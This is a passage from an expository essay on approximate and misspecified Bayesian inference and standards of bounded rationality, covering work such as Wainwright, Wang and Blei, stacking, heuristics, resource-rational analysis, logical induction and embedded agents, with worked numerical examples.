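If the new observation is pure noise, the best prediction uses only the true frequencies. The algorithm returns exactly these frequencies when it runs on the fitted parameters, so its prediction is optimal even though both the parameters and the algorithm are wrong. With the true parameters, the same algorithm usually returns the wrong frequencies, and its prediction is worse.

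Wainwright also proved that these methods are stable, meaning that a small change in the parameters can cause only a limited change in the output. Compared with pure noise, a weak observation acts like a small change in the parameters, so the cancellation remains nearly complete. When the observation is almost free of noise, the approximation hardly matters because the observation nearly determines the answer. For noise levels in between, Wainwright derived an upper bound on the extra error, but the actual errors were far below it.

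The published version, *Estimating the “Wrong” Graphical Model*, adds a direct comparison of the true and fitted parameters on a grid of 64 variables whose neighbours tend to agree. Each measurement is α times the signal plus noise with variance 1 − α². For every α up to about 0.40, where the noise variance is 0.84, the algorithm made larger errors with the true parameters than with the fitted ones. Above 0.40, the true parameters did slightly better.

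Using the same approximation for both fitting and prediction doesn't guarantee good results. Wainwright also tested ordinary belief propagation, a message-passing algorithm, with parameters fitted to match it. When the links between variables were weak, both belief propagation and the tree-reweighted method had errors less than 1% above the minimum, and belief propagation was slightly better. When the links were strong, belief propagation's error rose to as much as 50% above the minimum and was sometimes worse than that of a model that ignored the links. The algorithm still converged, but Wainwright found that this breakdown coincides with the appearance of several possible solutions. The tree-reweighted method has only one solution and remained stable.

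These results concern a learner who is committed to a particular algorithm. They give no reason to prefer a wrong model if the learner has enough computation to run a better algorithm. The difficulty is in using the true parameters rather than learning them, since Wainwright notes that fast methods can find them with enough data.

### Does the approximation matter less with more data?

In Wainwright's problem, the family of models contains the true process. Wang and Blei show that when it doesn't, the error from approximation can become negligible compared with the error from using the wrong model. They measure the model error as the total variation distance between the true process and the exact posterior's predictions, and the approximation error as the total variation distance between those predictions and the variational posterior's predictions. As data accumulate, the ratio of the second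 distance to the first goes to zero.

By Berk's theorem, the exact posterior shrinks to a point at the KL-closest parameter. A factorised variational posterior can shrink to the same point. The usual objection to it is that it ignores correlations between parameters, but this doesn't matter in the limit because a single point has no correlations. Both posteriors then make the same predictions.

For example, suppose a learner predicts measurements whose mean is the sum of two unknown parameters. The learner assumes a noise variance of 1, but the true noise variance is 4. After n observations, the exact posterior variance of the sum is 3.8/n, while the factorised approximation gives 0.38/n, the same ratio as for the two room temperatures in the discussion of variational inference. After ten observations, the exact posterior predicts the next measurement with a variance of 1.38 and the approximation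 with a variance of 1.04. After a thousand, the variances are 1.004 and 1.000, so the choice between them no longer matters, but both are still far below 4.

Wang and Blei tested the theorem by fitting a model that allowed only 10 topics to simulated documents that mixed 15. With about 200 documents or more, variational inference predicted new text about as well as a much slower sampling method. They conclude that someone who wants good predictions should work on the model rather than the approximation.

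Their basic theorem assumes independent observations, a fixed number of parameters, a smooth model with a single KL-closest parameter, and a prior that gives some weight to the region around that parameter. It also assumes that the search finds the best approximation in the whole family, though in practice it may stop at a worse one. The conclusion applies only to prediction, and Wang and Blei warn that neither posterior reliably measures uncertainty about the parameters when the model is wrong.

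Wainwright's fitted parameters stay wrong even with infinite data. This doesn't contradict the basic theorem, which assumes that the learner can calculate the likelihood exactly and approximates only the posterior over the parameters. Wainwright's learner can't calculate the likelihood, and a learner who replaces it with an approximation may converge to a different parameter.

### A new scene every time

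A perceiver has to infer the latent variables behind each image as well as learn the model's parameters. Someone who has seen a million scenes may know a great deal about how light behaves, but has only the current image as evidence of the shape of the object in front of them. Each new image has its own latent variables, so the posterior over them doesn't narrow as experience accumulates.

Wang and Blei extend their theorems to models with a new latent variable for every data point. The extension covers the parameters that all data points share and the prediction of new data, which is calculated by averaging exactly over the new latent variables. It does not bound the error in an approximate posterior for one object's shape. In the tile example, the learner already had unlimited data, and the approximation still caused a loss of up to 2.6%.

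So the theorem gives some reason to think that approximation does little lasting harm to what a perceiver learns about the world in general. That reason doesn't extend to the perceiver's judgement of a particular scene, which improves only with more information about the same scene, such as from a longer look or a touch.

### When an unfinished calculation beats a finished one

Yao, Vehtari and Gelman (2020), in *Stacking for Non-mixing Bayesian Computations*, found that Markov chains that get stuck at one explanation, which normally make the answer worse, can be an advantage if the model is wrong. They run many chains from scattered starting points, let each settle wherever it can, and combine them by stacking, as if each chain were a separate model.

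In one of the paper's examples, half of all measurements cluster around 10 and the other half around −10. Each cluster follows a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails. The model allows only one cluster, with an unknown centre. The posterior has a peak near each cluster, but each measurement near 10 typically multiplies the odds in favour of the peak there by about 100. A surplus of four such measurements gives odds of roughly 90 million to one. In a simulation with 100 measurements, the exact posterior put almost all its probability on the peak near 10, although about half of the measurements lay near −10. Stacking gave the peak near 10 a weight of 0.52.

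Yao and colleagues prove that in large samples the exact posterior concentrates on one of the two peaks, while stacking gives each a weight near one half. Their formulas give an excess log loss per measurement of about 1.70 for the exact posterior and about 0.01 for stacking. A perfect sampler would reproduce the exact posterior, so its predictions would be just as poor.

The improvement comes from the stacking weights, which correct for the wrong model, while the stuck chains only supply the distributions to be combined. Suppose two thirds of the measurements cluster around 5 and the rest around −5, and the model is a single normal distribution with variance 1. The posterior then has one peak, at about 1.7, where there are hardly any measurements. Every chain finds this peak, so stacking has nothing else to combine. The predictively oriented posterior of McLatchie and colleagues doesn't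 depend on separate peaks, so it could still spread its weight over both clusters.

Stacking can also help when the model is right. Yao and colleagues fitted a correct two-cluster model to 30 measurements, and four of eight chains got stuck at a solution with the clusters swapped. Stacking gave those chains little weight because they predicted badly, which brought the answer closer to the exact posterior rather than improving on it.

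In a more realistic test, they fitted a topic model to 2,025 paragraphs of *Pride and Prejudice*. With five topics, the highest-weighted chain received a weight of only 0.20, so reporting a single run would have left out most of the useful alternatives. They acknowledge that nobody can be sure of having found every important peak. Finding them all is essentially impossible in a problem with a huge number of possible combinations.

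### Do simpler rules predict better?

Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) make the broader claim, in *Homo Heuristicus*, that ignoring information can make predictions more accurate even when gathering and processing it would take no effort. They discuss two heuristics for judging which of two things scores higher, such as which of two cities has more people. Tallying counts the cues in favour of each, giving every cue the same weight. Take-the-best checks the cues in order, starting with the one that is most often right, and decides by the first one that distinguishes the two.

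Across 20 data sets, both rules predicted new cases better than multiple regression, which estimates the best weight for each cue, although regression fitted the original data better. Take-the-best looked up an average of only 2.4 cues, compared with 7.7 for the other two methods. A 2003 study by Nick Chater, Mike Oaksford and two colleagues found that more complex methods, including a neural network, overtook take-the-best on the city problem when there were many training examples. Brighton pointed out that they had tested the methods partly on the training data. When he tested only on new cases, take-the-best did better at every sample size.

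Gigerenzer and Brighton explain these results by splitting a method's average squared error into three parts:

total error = bias² + variance + noise.

A family of models that excludes the truth can predict better than one that includes it, even when computation is unlimited. In one simulation, the true curve was a cubic and the learner had 30 noisy observations. Quadratics can't match a cubic, so they had bias, meaning that their average answer over many samples differed from the truth. Polynomials of degree 10 can match a cubic, but they had more variance, meaning that their answers changed more from sample to sample. The quadratics predicted better because of their lower variance.

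The advantage of ignoring dependencies between cues depends on the environment. Gigerenzer and Brighton compared take-the-best, which ignores these dependencies, with a version that accounts for them. Take-the-best did better in one artificial environment and worse in another, even though it had no bias in the second.

In *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, Parpart, Jones and Love reply that discarding information is never optimal if computation is unlimited. Their earlier conference abstract, *Heuristics as a special case of Bayesian Inference*, describes Bayesian versions of two standard regression methods that pull the weights towards a prior. As the priors become more extreme, the models provably turn into tallying and take-the-best.

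An invented example shows how both sides can be right. Suppose a learner knows the average weight of two cues but not the difference d between the first cue's weight and that average. Across many problems, d has a mean of zero and a variance of 1, and an estimate of d from n observations has a sampling variance of 40/n. Tallying assumes that d is zero, regression uses the estimate unchanged, and a Bayesian with the right prior multiplies the estimate by 1/(1 + 40/n).

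| Observations | Squared error in d: tallying | Regression | Bayesian with the right prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 4 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.040 | 0.038 |

With ten observations, tallying easily beats regression. But regression is a weak comparison here, because it ignores that the two weights tend to be similar. Bayesian inference uses both this fact and the data, and does best at every sample size. It approaches tallying as the prior variance shrinks to zero, and regression as the variance grows without limit.

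The Bayesian's advantage depends on the prior. A Bayesian whose prior gave d a variance of 100 would have an error of about 3.7 with ten observations, far worse than tallying. A heuristic that suits its environment can therefore be more accurate than Bayesian inference with a poorly matched prior.

None of this shows that saving computation improves accuracy. The Bayesian correction in the example takes a single multiplication, and tallying outperforms regression because data are scarce. Computation matters more when the likelihood is too hard to calculate. *The ABC of heuristics* (2026) treats heuristics as a form of likelihood-free inference, which compares a few summaries of the data, such as counts, instead of calculating the probability of all the details. In an experiment where people used the timing of activations to work out which components activated others, a model of this kind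 matched their judgements at least as well as full Bayesian models and earlier heuristics. This result is evidence about how people cope with a hard calculation, but it doesn't show how accurate their judgements were.

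## By what standard should a finite agent's inference be judged?

An agent's excess loss is the same whether the agent was careless or would have needed 40 trillion years to do better. Philosophers, computer scientists and psychologists have proposed several standards that account for an agent's limits.

### Must a rational person know all of logic?

Probability theory gives every logical truth a probability of 1, and if A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. An agent whose beliefs always meet these requirements is logically omniscient. For example, logic alone settles whether the statement "no setting of these 30 switches meets every condition on the list" is true. A logically omniscient agent immediately gives it a probability of 0 or 1, but a finite agent may have to check about a billion settings first.

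The usual defence of requiring certainty about logical truths is a betting argument. A person who gives the statement a probability of 50% should be willing to sell, for 50 cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if it is true. If the statement is a logical truth, the seller is certain to lose 50 cents. But a buyer who also hasn't checked the settings can't tell that the bet is safe. In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed replacing logical possibility with what is possible as far as the person knows. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that exactly one setting works or that none does. After checking half the settings without success, they should be 67% confident that none works, and on Hacking's view this is fully rational.

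Hacking's standard is attainable but very lenient. A person who never checks anything violates no rule, because the standard includes no criterion for how much checking is worthwhile. The statistician I. J. Good addressed this in 1971 with what he called type II rationality, "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". On this view, the person should keep checking as long as the expected improvement in the decision is worth more than the time it takes.

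### The best program for the machine

Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, object that type II rationality only moves the difficulty to choosing which calculations to do. If it means finding the best sequence of calculations for each decision, a chess player must work out which positions are worth examining in the time left, and this could take longer than examining them.

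They propose choosing a program once instead of choosing calculations every time. Let V(l, M, E) be the expected utility that program l achieves when machine M runs it in environment E. A bounded-optimal agent runs

l* = argmax V(l, M, E), over all programs l that M can run.

A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold any of 2 to the power of 67 million different programs. At least one of them has the best expected results against a given group of chess players under tournament rules. Nobody knows which one, but it exists, so the standard can always be met. By contrast, a program that searches every line of play to the end would find the right move, but might take 10⁵⁰ times too long.

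The best program depends on the deadline as well as the machine. In one of Russell and Subramanian's examples, an agent has three procedures, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and give answers of quality 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If the deadline is known to be 8 seconds away, the agent should run the 7-second procedure. If the deadline is equally likely to come at any moment in the next 10 seconds, the 7-second procedure finishes in time only 30% of the time, so its expected quality is 0.21, and the 5-second procedure is better, with an expected quality of 0.25.

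Russell and Subramanian expect strict bounded optimality to be hard to achieve for richer sets of programs, so they also define a looser version. A program is asymptotically bounded-optimal if, for all sufficiently complex problems, it does at least as well on a machine that is faster by some constant factor as the best program does on the original machine. Such a program doesn't need to be given the deadline in advance, because it can run the best program for a 1-second deadline, then the best for 2 seconds, then 4 seconds and so on. With the three procedures above and a machine four times as fast, this method gives an answer of quality 0.7 after 2.75 seconds.

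Bounded optimality is a standard for an agent's behavior, so the agent need not have a posterior. A program that slows down only on shiny floors reaches the Bayes risk without calculating any probability, and it does better than one that draws five samples from the exact posterior. But applying the standard still requires a correct description of the environment. If the designer thinks half of all floors are wet, a program that always slows down will look best, however carefully the designer has allowed for computing time.

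### Applying the standard to people

Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, adapt bounded optimality to psychology. For a single decision, the best heuristic is the one that maximises

expected utility of the result − expected cost of reaching it,

over all the heuristics that a human brain can carry out. The cost includes time and attention that the person could have used for something else. Since nobody knows their environment completely, a second version averages this quantity over the environments that are consistent with what a person has learned and inherited.

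A researcher who uses the method specifies the problem people face, proposes a set of mental operations and the resources each one uses, derives the best strategy and compares it with people's behaviour. If the match is poor, the researcher revises the assumptions and tries again. The calculation of how many samples to draw before making a decision used this method.

People can still fall short of this standard, sometimes by deciding too slowly, although psychologists often say that people decide too quickly. Lieder and Griffiths cite a 2014 study by Philip Holmes and Jonathan Cohen in which people making simple perceptual judgements collected more evidence than was worthwhile, given that they could have used the time to earn rewards on further judgements.

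### When changing one's mind is costly

The same approach gives an exact formula for a simple case, which Gershman presents in *The Bayesian brain*, a lecture that credits a 2023 paper by Zhu and Griffiths. Suppose an observer pays a cost for moving away from the prior, in proportion to the KL divergence between the new belief and the prior. The observer also wants the new belief r to be close to the exact posterior. With λ as the price of moving, the best r minimises

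KL( r(z) ‖ p(z | x) ) + λ KL( r(z) ‖ p(z) ).

Replacing p(z | x) with p(x | z) p(z)/p(x) and collecting terms turns this into

(1 + λ) Σ r(z) log [ r(z) / ( p(z) p(x | z)^(1/(1+λ)) ) ] + log p(x).

The last term doesn't depend on r. The sum is a KL divergence plus a constant, once the expression under r(z) has been scaled to add up to one, so the minimum is at

r(z) ∝ p(z) p(x | z)^(1/(1+λ)).

The best belief an agent can reach with limited computation is therefore the prior times the likelihood raised to a power below 1. Statisticians use a generalised posterior of the same form when their model is wrong, but here the model is correct and the power is below 1 because updating takes computation.

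On a shiny floor with λ = 1, the likelihood ratio shrinks from 2 to √2, and the probability of wet is 13.6% instead of 18.2%. If a fall has a loss of 10, the observer still slows down and has no excess loss. If a fall has a loss of 6, slowing down is worthwhile only when the probability of wet is above 16.7%, so the observer walks normally and has an excess loss of 0.09 on each shiny floor.

Gershman compares the formula with experiments in which people judge which of two urns a sample came from. The analysis fits one coefficient for the log likelihood ratio and another for the log prior odds. Under exact Bayesian inference both would equal 1, whereas the formula lowers only the likelihood coefficient. People's coefficients were both below 1, though the prior coefficient was fairly close to it. The formula therefore explains the larger departure from Bayes' rule, in the likelihood coefficient,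 but not the smaller one in the prior coefficient.

The derivation also doesn't account for computing time. It penalizes the distance between the old belief and the new one, but not the computation needed to find the new one. An observer with thirty odours must still sum over about a billion combinations to make the new belief's probabilities add up to one.

### Deciding how to decide

If thinking uses an agent's limited resources, so does deciding how much to think. *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* describes this as a regress, in which every attempt to allow for an agent's limits creates a further decision problem. Some philosophers respond by weakening the rules of rationality, and others by letting an action's rationality depend on whether the process that produced it was rational. Philosophers have given the same two responses to the paper's other paradox, that it sometimes seems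 rational for a limited agent to act irrationally after deliberating rationally.

Bounded optimality stops the regress by having a designer optimise the program, which the agent then runs. Lieder and Griffiths give the same answer for people, except that evolution, childhood development and learning take the designer's place. They accept that choosing the best way to make each decision would be even less tractable than making it, so a resource-rational person will sometimes act on impulse and sometimes overthink. An isolated bad decision is therefore weak evidence against their account.

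The problem returns for an agent that has to manage its own computing while it runs. *Toward Agents That Reason About Their Computation* (2025) describes long-lived AI agents whose computing gets cheaper over time, so no fixed allocation stays right. The paper adds that deciding how much to compute must take far less computation than choosing an action usually does. This limits the regress in practice, but it makes the higher-level decision crude.

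### Can a researcher always find a suitable cost?

In a commentary on Lieder and Griffiths, Wei Ji Ma and Michael Woodford objected that researchers have no principled way to decide which mental resources are scarce. With enough freedom, a researcher could make almost any behaviour look like the best use of some limited resource. Lieder and Griffiths agreed that researchers need a better method for identifying constraints, but replied that the proposed limits must have empirical support or face further tests.

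Suppose a person gives a shiny floor a 13.6% chance of being wet. They may be updating under a penalty of λ = 1, or they may be an exact Bayesian who thinks that only 7.3% of floors are wet. This one estimate fits both explanations, but their estimate for a matte floor would distinguish them, because the penalized update gives 6.0% and the exact one gives 2.6%.

A third explanation, that the person has the wrong model, is harder to exclude. Someone who updates exactly and without effort, but believes that 71% of wet floors and 51% of dry floors are shiny, will give the same answers as the person with λ = 1 on both kinds of floor. The person with λ = 1 has the right model but finds updating effortful. A researcher could try to tell the two apart by offering a larger reward for accuracy. If effort is the cause and the person can make more of it, the answers should move towards 18.2% and 3.6%.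 If the cause is a false belief about shine, the answers should stay the same.

Lieder and Griffiths acknowledge that the success of resource-rational models cannot prove that people are resource-rational. They use optimality mainly to narrow down the unlimited number of mechanisms that might produce a given behaviour. This is a reasonable defence of the method, but it does not support the stronger conclusion that a person whose behaviour fits such a model is reasoning well.

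### Who finds the best program?

Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020), in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, argue that leaving the optimisation to evolution doesn't make it tractable. If finding the best heuristic is too hard for a brain, it may also be too hard for natural selection, which has had a long but finite time. Van Rooij and Kwisthout examine five readings of the claim that people only behave "as if" they were optimising, and conclude that none avoids the problem of intractability.

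Lieder and Griffiths concede part of this. They say the mechanisms of adaptation are also limited, so nobody should expect human heuristics to be perfectly resource-rational.

The objection is strong against the claim that an agent has reached the best program, but weaker against using the standard to compare programs. A judge can rank two chess programs by having them play a few thousand games on the same machine, without knowing which of the 2 to the power of 67 million possible programs is best. Without knowing the best program, however, the judge can't say how much room for improvement remains.

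### Is it always better to be more coherent?

Another response to logical omniscience is to keep the ideal and require finite agents to get as close to it as they can. A person's probabilities are coherent if they obey the laws of probability. Someone who gives rain tomorrow a 50% chance and no rain a 70% chance has incoherent probabilities. They would pay 50 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains and 70 cents for one that pays a dollar if it doesn't, so they would be certain to lose 20 cents.

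The nearest coherent pair is 40% and 60%. Moving there removes the certain loss and improves accuracy whatever the weather. The total squared error falls from 0.74 to 0.72 if it rains, and from 0.34 to 0.32 if it doesn't. Moving halfway gives half the protection and part of the gain in accuracy. In 2018 the philosophers Glauber De Bona and Julia Staffel showed that there is generally a way of moving towards coherence that provides both benefits.

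More coherent beliefs aren't always better. Probabilities of 10% for rain and 90% for no rain are coherent, but if it rains, their squared error is 1.62, more than twice that of the incoherent pair. Only some ways of making beliefs more coherent are safe. In *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value*, Konek accepts much of Staffel's case that such a nudge towards coherence makes beliefs better guides to action, but argues that her strategy needs a small change.

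Finding a safe route to coherence can also be intractable. Suppose an agent assigns probability 1 to each of several conditions on a set of on/off switches. Its beliefs are coherent exactly when some setting of the switches meets every condition. Checking coherence is therefore at least as hard as Boolean satisfiability, and an agent that can't tell whether its beliefs are coherent can hardly calculate the nearest coherent alternative.

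*Approximate Coherentism and Luck* (2021) points out that Bayesian updating can make an incoherent agent more incoherent, depending on what the agent happens to observe. Suppose an observer has the correct probabilities from the table of wet and shiny floors, except for giving "shiny" a probability of 0.40 instead of 0.44. Someone betting against them with one-dollar tickets can guarantee a profit of 4 cents. If the floor is shiny, the observer divides 0.08 and 0.36 by 0.40 and gets 20% for wet and 90% for dry, which exposes them to a guaranteed loss of 10 cents. If the floor is matte, their new probabilities are coherent. Two people who start with the same beliefs and follow the same rule can therefore end up with very different degrees of incoherence by luck.

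Perfecting one part of an inference can make the result worse when another part stays imperfect, as using the true parameters sometimes did for the two wet tiles. Coherence is useful to a finite agent when it comes with more accurate beliefs or fewer bad bets, but being closer to the ideal doesn't guarantee either.

### A stock market for mathematics

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) sets a standard for how beliefs about logic should improve over time. In its setup, every mathematical statement has a share worth one dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probability for a statement is the price at which it will buy or sell that share. Each day a theorem prover publishes more results, and the reasoner sets new prices.

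A trader is a rule for how much to buy or sell given the day's prices. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no polynomial-time trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

Suppose the market offers a share every day in a new statement that a distant digit of π is a 7. The price is always 30 cents, but only a tenth of the digits are 7s. A trader that keeps selling gains an average of 20 cents a share, and its profits can grow without limit. A logical inductor's prices therefore have to fall towards 10 cents, unless some fast calculation predicts the digits better. The inductor can learn this price for digits it hasn't yet had time to calculate.

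If shares paid out only when someone proved a statement, prices would measure provability rather than truth. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that the framework avoids this by valuing a trader's holdings in every world that propositional logic hasn't yet excluded, so a statement that nobody can ever prove may still have a price above zero.

Among other things, this criterion implies that a logical inductor's probabilities are coherent in the limit and that it learns to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) add in a shorter paper, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, that its beliefs outpace the theorem prover that supplies its evidence. Garrabrant and colleagues also give an algorithm that meets the criterion, but it is far too slow for practical use because each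 day it has to simulate more traders and search for prices that they can't exploit.

All these guarantees concern the long run. A reasoner that set absurd prices for the first billion days and good ones afterwards would still be a logical inductor, because traders could make only a finite profit from the bad days. No one can calculate a general limit on how long the prices take to settle, either. If someone could, an algorithm could wait until a statement's price was nearly final and then check whether it was closer to one dollar or to zero. That would separate every provable statement of arithmetic from every refutable one, which is provably impossible for any algorithm. Logical induction shows that a computable reasoner can approach coherence without ever being omniscient, but it doesn't give us a way to judge whether a particular person's beliefs are reasonable today.

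### An agent inside the world it is modelling

So far the agent has been separate from its environment, like a chess player facing a board. A real agent is part of the world, so the world contains the agent's memory and more. If the agent has n bits of memory and the world has more than n, the agent can't have a separate memory state for every state of the world. The world's laws may still have a short description. The rules of Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on or off according to their neighbours, fit in a few lines, although the grid can run any computer program. But an agent inside the grid can't store the state of the whole grid, and generally can't calculate the grid's future faster than the grid produces it.

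An agent's beliefs can also affect what it is trying to predict. For example, a lamp might turn on if a forecaster gives it less than a 50% chance of turning on, and stay off otherwise. The forecaster could know exactly how the lamp works and still have no accurate probability to announce.

More computing power doesn't necessarily remove misspecification. AIXI is an idealised agent that averages over every computable environment, but it is itself uncomputable. Its family of models therefore excludes any world that contains AIXI, and is misspecified for such a world.

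Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, is meant to work without a complete true model. Each of its hypotheses is a set of probability distributions rather than a single one. A hypothesis might require every second digit in a sequence to be zero and place no constraint on the others. Such a hypothesis can be true even if the world is far too complicated for the agent to model. Under each hypothesis, the agent judges a plan by its expected result for the worst distribution in the set. If the world fits one of the hypotheses, the aim is for the agent to learn to do at least as well as that hypothesis guarantees.

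Suppose an observer of the shiny floor knows only that between 5% and 20% of floors are wet. Over this range, the expected loss is at most 0.88 for slowing down only on shiny floors, 1 for always slowing down, and as much as 2 for never slowing down. The observer minimizes the worst-case loss by slowing down only on shiny floors, which is also the best rule for the true share of 10%. If the range is 5% to 30%, the worst-case loss for that rule rises to 1.12. The observer then always slows down, which has an expected loss of 1.00 at the true share instead of 0.64.

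An agent that prepares for the worst case may reject its original plan after learning something, because the worst distribution may change. Kosoy and Appel's update rule prevents this by keeping track of what the plan would have earned if the observation had been different. The theory still requires at least one hypothesis to be true in what it specifies. It also doesn't by itself make inference fast, and a hypothesis that leaves nearly everything open guarantees very little.

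### Learners that are too small to finish learning

An agent that can't store everything worth knowing may do better if it keeps replacing what it knows. Suppose 4% of floors are wet in summer and 40% in winter, and the two seasons are equally long. A learner without enough memory for a calendar might use the average of 22% and slow down only on shiny floors, at an expected loss of 0.93. A learner that keeps a running estimate from recent floors can stop slowing down in summer and always slow down in winter. Its expected loss is 0.70, apart from a few mistakes after each change of season. A learner with enough memory for a calendar could reach 0.70 with a fixed rule, so continued learning helps here only because memory is short.

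Russell and Subramanian noted in 1995 that an agent whose program is too small may have no stable best configuration and may have to rewrite itself as it becomes obsolete. Researchers in reinforcement learning, which studies agents that learn from rewards, now call the underlying idea the big world hypothesis.

Most studies of the big world hypothesis impose a limit on the agent from outside, such as a cap on memory. In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) derive the limit from the agent's place in the world. Their environment, like the Game of Life, can run any program, and each part changes according to nearby parts. The agent is a finite region of this environment. They prove that such an agent is equivalent to one that interacts with a partly hidden, infinitely large world, and that however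 large the agent is, some sequences of behaviour are beyond it.

They also define a goal called interactivity, which is high when an agent's future behaviour is complex but its past makes that behaviour much easier to predict. In the practical version, interactivity is the prediction error of a copy of the agent that has stopped learning, minus the error of the agent that keeps learning. They prove that an agent seeking this goal is limited by its capacity and is suboptimal if it stops learning.

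The result about stopping follows largely from the choice of goal, because if the agent stops learning, the two prediction errors are the same and interactivity is zero. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a small agent with some other goal must learn forever. If the share of wet floors never changed, even a learner with very little memory could find the best rule and keep it.

Lewandowski and colleagues tested the goal on agents that observe only their own actions, so each agent has to produce behaviour that it can't yet predict but can learn to predict. Agents that chose actions with a standard nonlinear network soon failed and produced no predictable pattern. Those with a deep linear network, whose layers only add and multiply, kept producing slowly changing waves of action. Adding layers raised their interactivity considerably, while widening the layers helped only a little. The failure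 of the nonlinear networks suggests that an agent needs both the capacity to keep adapting and a learning method that can use it.
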